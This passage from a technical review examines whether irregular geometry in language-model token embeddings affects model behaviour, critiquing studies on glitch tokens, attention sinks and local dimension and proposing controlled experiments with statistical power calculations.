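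Better arguments for instability depend on distances and meanings rather than on topology. If two unrelated groups of tokens meet at a pinch, some tokens from different groups will be very close together, and the model will have to treat them differently. If two embeddings are 0.1 apart and the right outputs differ by 1, the function must change at an average rate of at least 10 between them. This is a plausible reason to expect steep responses near a pinch, but it applies wherever unrelated tokens are close, including where two smooth sheets nearly touch. A behavioural experiment therefore needs matched controls that also have unrelated tokens nearby, or it could attribute an effect of crowding to singular points.

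Robinson and colleagues also suggest that irregular geometry could disturb the final step, in which the model scores each token. This is most plausible for GPT-2, which uses the same table of vectors for input and output. The other three models have separate output tables, so an irregularity in their input embeddings need not appear in their output vectors.

They are also concerned that distances measured along the surface of T may be unstable and may not reflect differences in meaning. That would be a problem for a researcher who uses such distances to interpret a model. It is less clear why it would affect the model itself, since a transformer works directly with the coordinates of its vectors and does not use distances along T.

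### Recovering the geometry from responses

Robinson, Dey and Kushner tested whether the geometry of the embeddings leaves a trace in a model's responses. They chose Llemma-7B because its weights are public, which let them compare the geometry they recovered from responses with the geometry of the embeddings themselves. The procedure for each of its 32,016 tokens was:

1. Clear the context window, so that earlier prompts have no influence.
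2. Prompt the model with the single token, after a fixed prefix if there is one.
3. Collect 30 response tokens.
4. At each position, record the three highest probabilities, without recording which tokens they belong to.
5. Treat the resulting 90 numbers as a new vector for the original token.

They then used their volume growth method to estimate a local dimension for each token from the new vectors. Collecting the responses took 13 hours on a laptop, and estimating the dimensions took another three.

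To check that the theorem applied, they used their 2024 estimate that no part of Llemma-7B's vocabulary has more than 14 dimensions. They doubled this to get a bounding manifold with d = 28. The single-token condition then requires more than 56 numbers, and they had 90. With their later estimate of 4,096, the theorem would not apply.

They also tried two measurements that needed more computation. One recorded a probability for all 32,016 tokens, aggregated over the 30 positions, and the other recorded all 32,016 probabilities for the first response token alone. They compared the three measurements on 200 tokens, half drawn at random from the whole vocabulary and half drawn at random from tokens whose embeddings have a local dimension below 5. The difference between the two groups appeared in all three measurements, although the estimates were biased and more variable than those from the embeddings.

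Across the full vocabulary, the dimensions estimated from the 90-number vectors were close to those of the embeddings at larger radii. Nearly isolated tokens, whose embeddings have a local dimension below 1, also had low estimates from the responses, though these were biased towards the median of about 10. The method obtained these estimates without using the embeddings or the identity of the response tokens.

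The evidence for singular points is much weaker. For the token "}" at the start of a word, the volume growth curve from the embeddings has clear corners, which Robinson, Dey and Kushner interpret as a high-dimensional sphere of radius about 1.2 around a lower-dimensional surface. The curve from the responses matches the slope of that surface at larger radii but has no corners. They acknowledge that stratifications are "not clearly visible" in the response data, so they assign only one dimension to each token. The experiment therefore recovered the overall dimension but not the corners, which the later test uses to flag tokens.

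They suggest that the missing small-scale structure is mostly noise with little effect on responses. However, vectors of 90 numbers cannot have a local dimension above 90, so they could not have reproduced a sphere with hundreds or thousands of dimensions in any case. The two larger measurements could have shown a much higher dimension but gave similar results on the 200 tokens, which gives the suggestion some support.

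Random sampling may also have obscured the corners. The method calls for repeating each prompt until the probabilities are stable, but 13 hours for 32,016 tokens is about 1.5 seconds per token. That leaves little time for repeats unless the software ran many prompts at once. With one response per prompt, two nearly identical tokens could receive very different vectors because the model randomly drew different first words.

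The recovered dimensions may also have a simpler explanation. Robinson and colleagues report that the Llemma-7B tokens with unusually low dimension at small radii often contain whitespace or non-printing characters, and some low-dimensional tokens may have been rare in the training data. If the model responds to many of these tokens in much the same way, their response vectors will have a low dimension too. Some responses in the experiment were odd. One raw byte produced a long run of zeros, another produced a date and time from 2008, and "}" produced only spaces. Robinson, Dey and Kushner suggest that the method may be finding glitch tokens. Repeating the experiment with the original embeddings but random weights in the layers would help test this explanation. The theorem should apply at least as well to that network, but its layers would contain nothing learned in training.

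None of this shows that flagged tokens produce worse or less stable answers. Robinson, Dey and Kushner did not compare flagged tokens with unflagged ones or measure how much responses vary. They summarize their result as "tokens that are near each other result in similar responses", which is closer to describing stability.

One could still test directly whether singular points persist by running the manifold test on the response vectors and checking whether it flags the same 33 tokens that it flagged in Llemma-7B's embeddings. If it flagged 33 tokens at random, about 0.03 would match on average, so even two or three matches would be hard to attribute to chance. The matched tokens would also need to have appeared in training at normal frequencies, since a group of rarely seen tokens could stand out in both sets of vectors without any singular point. A lack of matches would be harder to interpret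 unless the researcher first planted an artificial joint in the embeddings and confirmed that the test could still detect it in the responses.

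## How to test for unusual outputs at flagged tokens

Robinson and colleagues predict that when two prompts have the same meaning and only one contains a flagged token, the model's response to the one with the token will probably be less stable. This does not follow from their theorem that singular points persist into the output, because the theorem does not cover how strongly a model reacts to a small change in its input. They left testing the prediction to future work, and nobody appears to have published a test by October 2026. The nearest evidence comes from a comparison of two models' arithmetic and from research on glitch tokens.

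### What "less stable" means

Robinson and colleagues predict two kinds of instability. In their paper, they expect prompts with flagged tokens to give highly variable outputs when the same prompt is run repeatedly. On their conference poster, they expect small changes in a prompt to cause large changes in the response.

The main outcome should be sensitivity to small changes in the input, because the argument from geometry concerns what happens when the input moves a short distance. Variation between repeats of the same prompt should be a secondary outcome, since it arises because the model draws tokens at random. A stable model will give varied answers to "Name a fruit" because many answers are reasonable. A different model might answer "apple" with near certainty, then "pear" with near certainty once someone adds a space to the end of the prompt, and repeating either prompt would not reveal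 this sensitivity.

### GPT-2's number tokens

*Analyzing Large Language Model Behavior via Embedding Analysis* (Dey, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) tried to connect the geometry of GPT-2's and Llemma-7B's vocabularies to mathematical performance. It found that most of GPT-2's number tokens form a separate cluster with a far lower local dimension than the rest of the vocabulary, while Llemma-7B has few number tokens and they do not cluster.

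| | GPT-2 | Llemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 125 million | about 7 billion |
| Purpose | general text | mathematics |
| Number tokens | 1,694 | 44 |
| Median local dimension, number tokens | 15.8 | 6.84 |
| Median local dimension, other tokens | 498 | 10.5 |

They reason that GPT-2's number tokens lie on one largely connected manifold and that a transformer, being continuous, sends nearby tokens to nearby outputs. GPT-2 should therefore tend to treat numbers as interchangeable and do badly at mathematics. They gave GPT-2 and Llemma-7B more than 160,000 mathematical questions, and Llemma-7B answered five times as many correctly.

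That gap is weak evidence for their explanation. Llemma-7B has 56 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and was trained for mathematics, so we would expect it to do better whatever its embeddings looked like. It also has only 44 number tokens, so it builds nearly every number from single digits, whereas GPT-2 stores numbers such as 354 as single tokens and has to learn the properties of each one separately. Dey and colleagues do not report either model's accuracy, so a ratio of five could mean accuracies of 1 and 5 per cent or of 15 and 75 per cent.

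The reasoning is also flawed. A continuous network can still respond very differently to nearby tokens, and Llemma-7B is just as continuous as GPT-2. If low dimension made numbers hard to tell apart, the problem should be worse in Llemma-7B, because its number tokens have the lower dimension. The contrast within GPT-2 may also be exaggerated, since Quemy found that short vectors inflate the model's dimension estimates.

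Even if the explanation were right, it would not support the prediction about flagged tokens, because Dey and colleagues attribute GPT-2's errors to a region that is too smooth. The prediction is that failures of smoothness cause instability.

A comparison within one model would avoid most of these difficulties. One could test whether GPT-2 more often confuses pairs of number tokens whose embeddings are closer together, after controlling for how common the numbers are and how far apart they are in value. Repeating the test on the Pythia models, which come in many sizes trained on the same text, could help show whether the result depends on model size.

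### How researchers find glitch tokens

Glitch tokens are the best-documented case of single tokens that disrupt a model's output. A model may fail to repeat a glitch token, or may respond as if it were something else. In an example from *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a model asked about "fortawesome", part of the name of an icon library, described a fort-building game. It answered correctly when the user typed "fort awesome". *GlitchPatch* also cites reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but these are only a user's bug report and a forum post.

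The usual explanation for odd outputs at a token is too little training on that token. Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for tokens that are nearly or entirely absent from the training text in *Fishing for Magikarp*. The best-known example of such a token is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

The training process explains why such tokens have unusual vectors. Under plain gradient descent, each training step moves a token's output vector w by

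η(y − p)h,

where η is the learning rate, h is the final hidden state, p is the probability that the model gave the token, and y is 1 if the token was the correct one and 0 otherwise. For a token that never appears in the training text, y is always 0, so every step pushes w away from the current hidden state. All the absent tokens get nearly the same pushes, and their vectors drift together. In GPT-2 these are also the input embeddings. In a model with separate tables, an absent token's input embedding either keeps its random starting value or, if the training method steadily shrinks all weights, decays towards zero.

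Some detection methods look for these traces. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that glitch tokens tend to cluster in the embedding space. Its detector, GlitchHunter, repeatedly searches for such clusters and outperformed three simpler methods on eight open models. Land and Bartolo combined an analysis of the tokeniser with indicators computed from the model's weights. *GlitchProber* (2024) uses values from inside the model. It compresses these values for a small sample of tokens and trains a simple classifier on them to screen the rest of the vocabulary. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 across five models.

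Other methods start from behaviour. *GlitchMiner* (2024) searches for tokens that leave the model very uncertain about its prediction, measured by the entropy −Σ p log p of the next-token probabilities. It uses gradients to decide which nearby tokens to try next. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchQuiz, a set of questions about each token that draws on how people learn language.

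*GlitchPatch* tested every token in ten models' vocabularies with three GlitchQuiz tasks, which asked the model to repeat the token, spell it out and count its characters. The share of tokens that failed at least one task ranged from 11.9 per cent in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5 per cent in Mistral-7B. On average, about 22 per cent of these tokens failed only the counting task. Depending on the model, 6.8 to 9.6 per cent of all tokens failed the repetition task.

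These rates are too high for every failure to come from a token that was nearly absent from training. Failure also depends on the model's ability. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B share a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, but 17.2 per cent of those tokens failed in the smaller model and 12.4 per cent in the larger. "Glitch token" therefore covers a much wider group in *GlitchPatch* than in Land and Bartolo's work, and an experiment on flagged tokens should record each token's training frequency separately from whether the model can repeat it.

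### Whether glitch tokens and flagged tokens overlap

Robinson and colleagues suggest on their poster that irregular tokens may explain glitch tokens, but nobody appears to have measured how much the two groups overlap. Judging by the published lists, the overlap may be small. GPT-2's flagged tokens do not include the glitch token "SolidGoldMagikarp", and many of them, such as "playground", "Georgia" and "efficient", are ordinary words that any large collection of English text would contain. Mistral-7B's list does include a control character and a single raw byte, which are more plausible glitch tokens.

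Measuring the overlap would take little work, but chance matches are common because the definition of a glitch token is broad. If 19.5 per cent of Mistral-7B's tokens fail at least one of the three tasks, about 8 of its 40 flagged tokens should fail by chance. At least 14 would have to fail for the excess to pass a two-sided 5 per cent threshold. If only failures to repeat a token are counted, about 4 should fail by chance. Tang and colleagues tested a version of Mistral-7B tuned to follow instructions, so the tasks and the manifold test would both have to be rerun on the same version.

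Even a large overlap between flagged tokens and tokens with unusual outputs could arise because too little training might cause both. This is quite likely in GPT-2, because the embeddings of tokens absent from the training data cluster tightly, which could trigger the test on its own.

### The conjecture about hallucinations

*Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* links singular points to hallucinations (fluent but false statements). The argument is that ambiguous words sit at pinches in the embedding space, that the layers preserve these pinches, and that a model is unusually sensitive near them, which leads to unexpected associations and incoherent reasoning. The paper includes no experiment on hallucinations. The link between ambiguity and flagged tokens is unproven, the result about the layers applies to an idealised network, and nobody has tested whether models are unusually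 sensitive near pinches.

Sensitivity to wording is also different from error, since a model can give the same false answer to every version of a question or switch between two correct answers. Flagged tokens are too rare to directly explain most errors on short questions. Twenty tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary have less than a 3 per cent chance of including any of its 68 flagged entries. The suggestion that flagged tokens contribute to errors is a conjecture, and testing it would require factual questions with known answers, scored for both accuracy and stability.

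### Two prompts with the same meaning

Swapping a word for a synonym, the obvious way to make a pair of prompts, usually changes the meaning slightly. "Play area" could replace "playground" in some sentences, but it could also mean a corner of a supermarket. Names such as "Vladimir" and fragments such as "uddled" have no synonyms.

A better test keeps the text the same and changes how it is split into tokens. GPT-2 normally receives "playground" as one token, but a researcher can feed it "play" and "ground" as two tokens instead. The meaning stays the same, but only one version contains the flagged token.

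Tang and colleagues used this idea to repair glitch tokens. They tested five models on 2,000 glitch tokens each. The tasks were to answer a question about a named thing, copy text exactly or complete a name in computer code. The models' average accuracy was 45.2 per cent with the original tokens and 67.8 per cent with the replacements. Since the text had not changed, the original tokens must have caused part of the failure.

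Splitting a token can also do harm. When Tang and colleagues stopped Llama-3.1-8B's tokeniser from forming glitch tokens, some ordinary tokens that it built from the same pieces fell apart as well, and 9.7 per cent of all previously normal tokens then failed a task. In Qwen3.8-27B, "Infrastructure" passed as one token and failed as three. The experiment therefore has to split the matched controls too. If S is a measure of instability, the effect of interest is

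[S(flagged, whole) − S(flagged, split)] − [S(control, whole) − S(control, split)].

Suppose instability is 0.30 for whole flagged tokens and 0.34 for split ones, compared with 0.20 for whole controls and 0.32 for split ones. Splitting raises instability by only 0.04 for flagged tokens but by 0.12 for controls. The estimated effect of the flagged tokens is the difference, 0.08.

The rule for splitting tokens, such as undoing the tokeniser's last merge, has to be fixed in advance. Tang and colleagues instead searched for the split that worked best for each token, which fixed 85 per cent of glitch tokens, compared with 38 to 44 per cent in three models when they only undid the last merge. That search is sensible for repairs, but in an experiment, using it for flagged tokens alone would favour splits that make the whole token look bad. The pieces should also be unflagged, and single characters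 that cannot be split have to be left out.

### Controls and undertraining

Each flagged token needs about five matched controls, which should also lie about as close to tokens with unrelated meanings as it does.

Undertraining needs its own term in the analysis. Pythia-6.9B is a good model for this because its training text is public, so a researcher can count how often each token occurred. A simple regression is

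S = α + β₁F + β₂ log(1 + n) + error,

where S is now the instability with the token whole minus the instability with it split, F is 1 for a flagged token and 0 for a control, n is the number of times the token occurred in training, and α is a separate constant for each flagged token and its five controls. The prediction is that β₁ is positive. If it is positive only when the term for n is left out, undertraining explains the result.

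For a model whose training text is not public, Land and Bartolo's indicators can replace n. Since these indicators come partly from the model's vectors, adjusting for them could remove a real effect of geometry along with the effect of undertraining. The analysis should therefore report results with and without this adjustment. It should also be repeated without the tokens that the model cannot copy, to check whether a few glitch tokens account for the whole effect.

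Comparing Llemma-7B with Mistral-7B provides another kind of control, because the two models reportedly share a vocabulary but have different flagged tokens. For every token flagged in either model, one can subtract its instability in Llemma-7B from its instability in Mistral-7B. If the prediction is right, the difference should be higher for the 40 tokens flagged in Mistral-7B than for the 33 flagged in Llemma-7B. Spelling and dictionary meaning can't explain such a result, because they are the same for each token in both models. Training frequency could still explain it, because Llemma-7B was trained on far more mathematics and code. It would be wise to check first that the vocabularies match token by token, since Robinson and colleagues list 32,016 entries for Mistral-7B, while Tang and colleagues list 32,000 for the version they tested.

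### Measuring the responses

For the main outcome, the researcher makes small edits elsewhere in the prompt, such as removing the final full stop, adding a line break or changing "do not" to "don't". The token under test stays where it is. After each edit, the researcher compares the new next-token probabilities, q, with the original ones, p. A suitable measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = ½(p + q),

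where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 90 per cent before an edit and 60 per cent after it, and "no" has the rest in both cases, the divergence is about 0.09. The average over all the edits is the instability score for that prompt. It involves no random draws, so the model needs to process each version only once.

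Three secondary outcomes cover other ways in which a response could be unusual:

- Agreement across paraphrases is the share of pairs of rewordings to which the model gives the same short answer. All the rewordings have to contain the token.
- Agreement across repeats is the chance that two randomly drawn answers to the same prompt match. Fifty draws per prompt give 1,225 pairs. The questions should have one correct answer, or the measure will mostly reflect how open they are.
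- Failure to repeat is best measured by the probability that the model gives to the correct copy, which carries more information than a pass or a fail. GPT-2 does not reliably follow instructions, so its prompt should show several strings, each followed by a copy, before the one under test.

The researcher should name the main outcome before running anything. With four independent outcomes and a 5 per cent threshold for each, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19 per cent.

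Known glitch tokens should go through the same procedure. If the measures do not detect unusual outputs even for these tokens, a negative result for flagged tokens would be very weak evidence that their outputs are normal.

### How many tokens the test needs

The sample size is the number of tokens, however many prompts the researcher writes. Twenty prompts for each of 68 flagged tokens, with 50 draws per prompt, give 68,000 responses, but the sample is still 68 flagged tokens. Extra prompts make each token's score more precise. If the standard deviation of scores between prompts is twice that between tokens, the standard deviation of the token scores is about 2.2 times what perfect measurement would give with one prompt per token, and about 1.1 times with twenty.

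With n flagged tokens and five controls for each, the smallest difference that the experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting at a two-sided threshold of 5 per cent is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/n + 1/(5n)),

measured in standard deviations of the token scores. The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the required power. For GPT-2's 68 manifold rejections, this gives 2.80 × 0.133, or about 0.37. An effect of that size would put the average flagged token above about 64 per cent of the controls. For GPT-2's seven fibre bundle rejections at larger radii, it gives 2.80 × 0.414, or about 1.16, which would put the average flagged token above 88 per cent of the controls. Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes a large sample. A t-test on seven matched sets would need a difference of about 1.4.

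More controls would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would lower the figure for 68 tokens only from 0.37 to 0.34. Closer matching can lower it more, to about 0.26 if the scores within each matched set have a correlation of 0.5.

False flags are a bigger obstacle than the number of tokens. If the published p-values have no correction across the vocabulary, chance alone would produce about 50 of GPT-2's 68 rejections, leaving about 18 genuine ones. If only those 18 tokens had unusual outputs, they would need an effect of about 1.4 to raise the average of all 68 by 0.37. The table gives the same calculation for other lists, under the same assumption about the p-values.

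| Tokens tested | Number | Detectable difference in averages | Share not due to chance | Effect needed at those tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All manifold rejections, four models | 195 | 0.22 | 15% | 1.4 |
| All manifold rejections, GPT-2 | 68 | 0.37 | 26% | 1.4 |
| p-value below 10⁻⁴, four models | 48 | 0.44 | 67% | 0.7 |
| Kept at a 5 per cent false discovery rate, four models | 15 | 0.79 | 95% | 0.8 |

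The 48 strongest rejections make a better test than all 195. They could reveal an effect half as large as the full set could, with a quarter as many tokens to test. Pooling them requires comparing each token with controls from its own model and dividing the difference by that model's standard deviation, so that a generally unstable model does not dominate the result.

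## How to test for unusual attention at geometric outliers

A flagged token could also disturb a model earlier in its computation, by receiving or giving an unusual share of attention. A test for this has to separate it from a much larger effect. In most language models, the first token of a text receives a large share of the attention, whatever that token is.

Each layer contains several attention heads. At every position, a head computes three vectors from the hidden state: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that position i gives to position j, which is either earlier or the same, is

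Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d),

where d is the number of coordinates in a key and m runs over all positions up to i. This formula is called the softmax, and it makes the weights from each position add up to 1. The head then outputs the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

### Attention sinks and very long hidden states

An attention sink is a position that receives much of the attention while carrying little content. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30 per cent of its attention on average. By this measure, 97 per cent of the heads in Mistral-7B and 77 per cent in GPT2-XL had one. With random tokens instead of text, the figures were still 75 per cent for Mistral-7B and 70 per cent for GPT2-XL, so most of these sinks do not depend on what the text means.

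Sinks usually coincide with hidden states that have far larger norms than the rest. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that one or two early layers add enormous values to a few coordinates of these states, later layers carry the values along, and the last few layers cancel them. The early layers act roughly as an amplifier with output λ(s·h)², where h is the normalised hidden state, s is a fixed direction and λ is very large. Only hidden states that point along s trigger this amplification.

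The first token does so reliably because it can attend only to itself. Its attention step is therefore the same linear map in every text, and that map turns its state towards s. Something similar can happen to full stops and line breaks, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves. Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary entry first in turn. In all seven models tested, over 98 per cent of entries produced a very long state in that position, but they rarely did so at later positions.

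Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) ran a similar test on GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*. The vast majority of LLaMa's tokens had long state vectors when placed first, so the effect was not limited to the special marker that normally opens a text. The vectors' average length was large in the middle layers and small in the earliest and latest layers. The researchers often left the first position out of later plots because its length hid the structure of the other positions.

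### How these states would look to a volume growth test

Suppose that hidden states have 4,096 coordinates with a typical size of 1, so their length is about 64. A first-position state also has two coordinates of 1,000, so its length is about 1,416. Nearly all of 50,000 ordinary states will lie between 1,413 and 1,421 away from it. If the first-position state is the only long state in the sample, a ball around it stays empty up to a radius of about 1,413, and the estimated dimension is 0 or undefined. Just beyond that radius, the ball takes in almost all the ordinary states at once, with a slope of about 1,300, but neither this slope nor the estimate of 0 describes the shape of the space.

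Adding first-position states from other texts may not help. The first state depends only on the first token, so if every text opens with the same marker, the extra states are exact copies. If the texts open with different tokens, the long states form a second cloud, and the growth curve is flat across the gap between the clouds, just as it would be for two smooth clouds far apart.

Normalisation, which most models apply before each attention step, changes the distances between states again. A common version replaces h with √n·h/|h|, where n is the number of coordinates. In the example, two long states that were about 90 apart become about 4 apart, while ordinary states remain about 90 apart. Sun and colleagues observed this in Llama 2 7B, where the long states pointed in almost the same direction. The long states are therefore remote and scattered before normalisation but tightly clustered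 afterwards, and either arrangement could make the test reject a smooth space.

### Sinks as reference frames

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, offer a geometric account of sinks. They propose that a sink works like the origin of a map, a fixed point from which the model can orient all its other vectors. They analysed language models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, Phi and Pythia families, and two models that read text in both directions, mostly using 500 short sentences from Wikipedia. They distinguish three types of frame:

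- **Centralised:** in Llama-3.2-3B, all 120 heads that specialised in one token specialised in the first.
- **Distributed:** Qwen2.5-7B had only seven specialised heads, and the favoured token was a comma in 65 per cent of cases.
- **Bidirectional:** in XLM-RoBERTa, 77 heads specialised in the markers at the start and end of the text.

Ruscio and colleagues measured the topology of attention, not of the hidden states. They defined the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention weight, then counted connected pieces and loops. Two tokens with nearly identical hidden states can therefore be far apart if neither attends to the other. In Llama-3.2-3B, the number of pieces stayed at 26.43 in every layer, which they interpreted as a sign of a stable frame. But the method starts by treating each token as its own piece, so this number may be little more than the average number of tokens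 per sentence.

Ruscio and colleagues' explanation for the first token's advantage is also doubtful. Many models encode position by rotating queries and keys through an angle that grows with the position, and Ruscio and colleagues argue that the first token is privileged because its rotation is zero. But the rotations affect the score between two tokens only through the difference in their positions, so numbering the positions from 100 instead of 0 would leave every score unchanged, although no token would then have zero rotation. Gu and colleagues also found that sinks vanished in Mistral-7B and two Llama models when a text consisted of one token repeated, even though the first copy still had zero rotation.

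The claim that frames appear within eight training steps is based on very small changes. In four Pythia models, the concentration of attention on sinks rose by 0.0001 to 0.0013 over those steps. In a small Llama-style model that Gu and colleagues trained, sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

### Softmax and over-mixing

A simpler account is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head that has nothing useful to retrieve must still put its attention somewhere. Attending to a position with a short value vector changes the head's output least. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector is unusually short in LLaMA3-8B. When they replaced softmax with a sigmoid function whose weights need not add up to 1, no sinks emerged in models of up to a billion parameters. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, for a task that requires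 a special response only at a trigger, a softmax model with low error must form a sink at the other positions. A model with ReLU attention can solve the task without one.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Each attention step blends information from different positions, and too many steps could make all the hidden states alike. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model without the opening marker. This evidence is only suggestive, because removing the marker also gives the model an unfamiliar kind of input. In a smaller model trained with a fixed marker, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

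The evidence conflicts on whether longer training contexts produce more attention sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks with a context of 128 tokens, but many with longer contexts. Sun and colleagues trained models of 7 billion parameters and found about as many sinks with 256 tokens as with 4,096. The sinks mostly disappeared when only predictions late in a long text counted towards the training loss, which suggests that sinks help with short-range prediction. The two studies differ in model size and amount of training text, so the conflict is unresolved.

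These accounts are compatible. Softmax explains why surplus attention has to go somewhere, and over-mixing or short-range prediction could explain why a model benefits from having a place to send it. None of these accounts requires a singular point. Ruscio and colleagues start by defining the representation space as a smooth manifold, so their reference points are special places on a smooth surface.

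### Why an outlier or a sink need not be singular

An extremely long vector can lie on a smooth surface that extends far from the origin, or it can be an isolated point, which is a zero-dimensional manifold. Sun and colleagues changed one part of their 7-billion-parameter model at a time and showed that a vector's length does not guarantee an attention sink.

| Variant | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
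|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Separate gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The second and third variants have sinks without the extreme values, while the last has far larger values and few sinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites another method that suppresses the extreme values but keeps the sinks.

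Sinks also depend on position and context, whereas Robinson and colleagues flagged tokens using only the embedding table, which contains no information about either. Almost any token placed first will probably become a sink, whether or not it was flagged. The table can still matter, because Sun and colleagues attribute the behaviour of full stops and line breaks partly to the direction of their embeddings. But the direction of an embedding does not imply that the space around it is irregular.

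None of these studies compares attention at flagged and unflagged tokens.

### Comparing flagged tokens with controls

The experiment should use the same models and matched controls as the test of outputs. It should put each flagged token and each of its controls, one at a time, in the same slot of the same text, such as the 20th position. The text can be a plain list of words, because word fragments have no natural place in a sentence. Every text should open the same way and have no punctuation near the slot. Since a token cannot affect earlier positions, everything before the slot is identical, and any difference in attention must come from the token in the slot.

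For each head, the researcher records three quantities:

- attention received, which is the average weight that later positions give to the slot
- attention given, which is how the slot spreads its own weight over earlier positions
- self-attention, which is the weight that the slot gives to itself, and which Sun and colleagues link to the formation of long states

Sinks elsewhere in the text can distort the first two. If position i gives a total weight of sᵢ to the first token and any delimiters, the corrected weight for every other position is

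A′ᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ / (1 − sᵢ).

This is exactly what the softmax would give if the head ignored those positions. Suppose a flagged token receives 2 per cent of the attention in a text where the sink takes 80 per cent, and a control receives 1 per cent where the sink takes 90 per cent. The raw figures differ by a factor of two, but both tokens receive 10 per cent of the attention left after the sink. The raw difference comes from the strength of the sink, which the researcher should report separately. It also helps to multiply each weight by the length of the value vector after the head's output projection, because a position can receive a lot of attention and contribute almost nothing to the head's output.

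Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so testing each one separately at a 5 per cent threshold would produce about 51 false positives. The main outcome should therefore be the average over all heads. To find individual heads, one can shuffle the "flagged" label within each matched set many times and see how large the biggest difference across heads becomes by chance. A full stop in the slot can serve as a positive control, because full stops often receive extra attention, which the method should detect.

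**Vector length.** The outliers and their matched controls have embeddings of similar length, but their hidden states may still differ in length in later layers. Normalisation ensures that multiplying a hidden state by ten hardly changes its queries, keys or values in that layer. Length matters indirectly, because updates from later layers barely change the direction of a very long hidden state, so its keys stay much the same from layer to layer. As with the indicators of undertraining, the researcher should report results with and without an adjustment for hidden-state length.

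**Geometry in each layer.** A token flagged in the embedding table may have an ordinary neighbourhood two layers later. To check, the researcher can collect 50,000 hidden states per layer, each from the 20th position of a different document, and count how many lie within each distance of the test token's state. This reference sample should exclude delimiters and all the test tokens. Otherwise common tokens would have more near-copies of themselves as neighbours than rare tokens would. The researcher should run the test before and after normalisation, since attention uses the normalised states.

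A link between irregular geometry and attention would be credible if flagged tokens still differed from their controls after all these corrections, at several positions in the text and in more than one model. The strongest evidence would be a difference in attention that appears in layers where the token's hidden state is still irregular and fades in the others. The first layer is especially informative because it works on embeddings that context has not yet altered.

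The difference in attention is only a length effect if it disappears once the controls have vectors of the same length, or if unflagged tokens with equally long vectors also show it. It is probably a length effect too if the test flags the hidden states before normalisation but not after. If the difference occurs only when the token comes first, or only in the attention weights before the correction for sinks, it would reflect ordinary sink behaviour.

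## Whether decision points in a sequence show a change in local geometry

In the tests of outputs and attention, researchers start from irregular points and look for unusual behaviour. They can also start from behaviour, by finding pivot points, where a choice strongly affects what follows, and measuring the geometry there. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (Curry, Lagasse and colleagues, 2025) reports that the local dimension of a game-playing agent's internal vectors rises around such points, but shows this for only two runs of the game. Researchers have also linked uncertainty in language models to several geometric quantities, though none of the studies below tested whether pivot points are singular points.

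### The two-coin game

The agent has to collect two coins in a room while avoiding moving spotlights. It gains 1 point for each coin and loses 0.005 for every step, plus another 0.05 if the step is in a spotlight. It starts at a random place, but the coins are always in the same two places. The agent's network turns each 84×84-pixel screen into a vector of 256 numbers. Two transformer layers then combine this vector with earlier ones, and the network outputs a probability for each action.

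Curry and colleagues ran the trained agent 250 times. The average run took 18 steps, which gave about 4,500 vectors. For each vector, they fitted a line to the volume growth curve between the 50th and 90th nearest neighbours and took its slope as the local dimension. They chose this range because it was where the curves looked straightest in the sample they inspected. The estimates formed four clusters, at 6 to 8, 9 to 10, 11 to 13 and 14 to 21. When they used a fixed range of distances instead, the estimates ran from 6 to 45, and some vectors had too few neighbours for any estimate.

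They then looked at 20 screens from each cluster. Screens with a low dimension tended to come from early in a run, when there were few spotlights, and screens with a high dimension often had many spotlights. They plotted the growth curves of eight vectors, two from each cluster. In four of the curves, the slope falls and then rises, which they take as evidence against a fibre bundle and for a stratified space. They report no p-values for the rises, and a stratified space can produce almost any growth curve.

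Curry and colleagues tracked the local dimension through two runs. In both, it spiked around the time the agent collected each coin, and the second spike was higher than the first. In one run, the highest value came at step 12, when a second spotlight entered the screen. They describe the agent as torn between heading for the coin and avoiding the spotlight. The dimension rose again at step 15, when the agent briefly faced away from the coin, which it collected at step 16.

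In the other run, the agent collected the first coin at step 9 and then faced away from the second, "as if deciding which policy to pursue". The local dimension dropped once the agent headed for the second coin. The dimension peaked at step 13, when four spotlights were on the screen, and fell when two of them merged. Curry and colleagues conjecture that different strata correspond to different courses of action and that the local dimension rises where strata meet.

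### Other explanations for the spikes

Coins are so frequent in these short runs that a spike near one is weak evidence of a link. In an 18-step run with the first coin near the middle and the second at the end, eight steps are within two steps of a coin, so a spike at a random time would fall in that range 44 per cent of the time.

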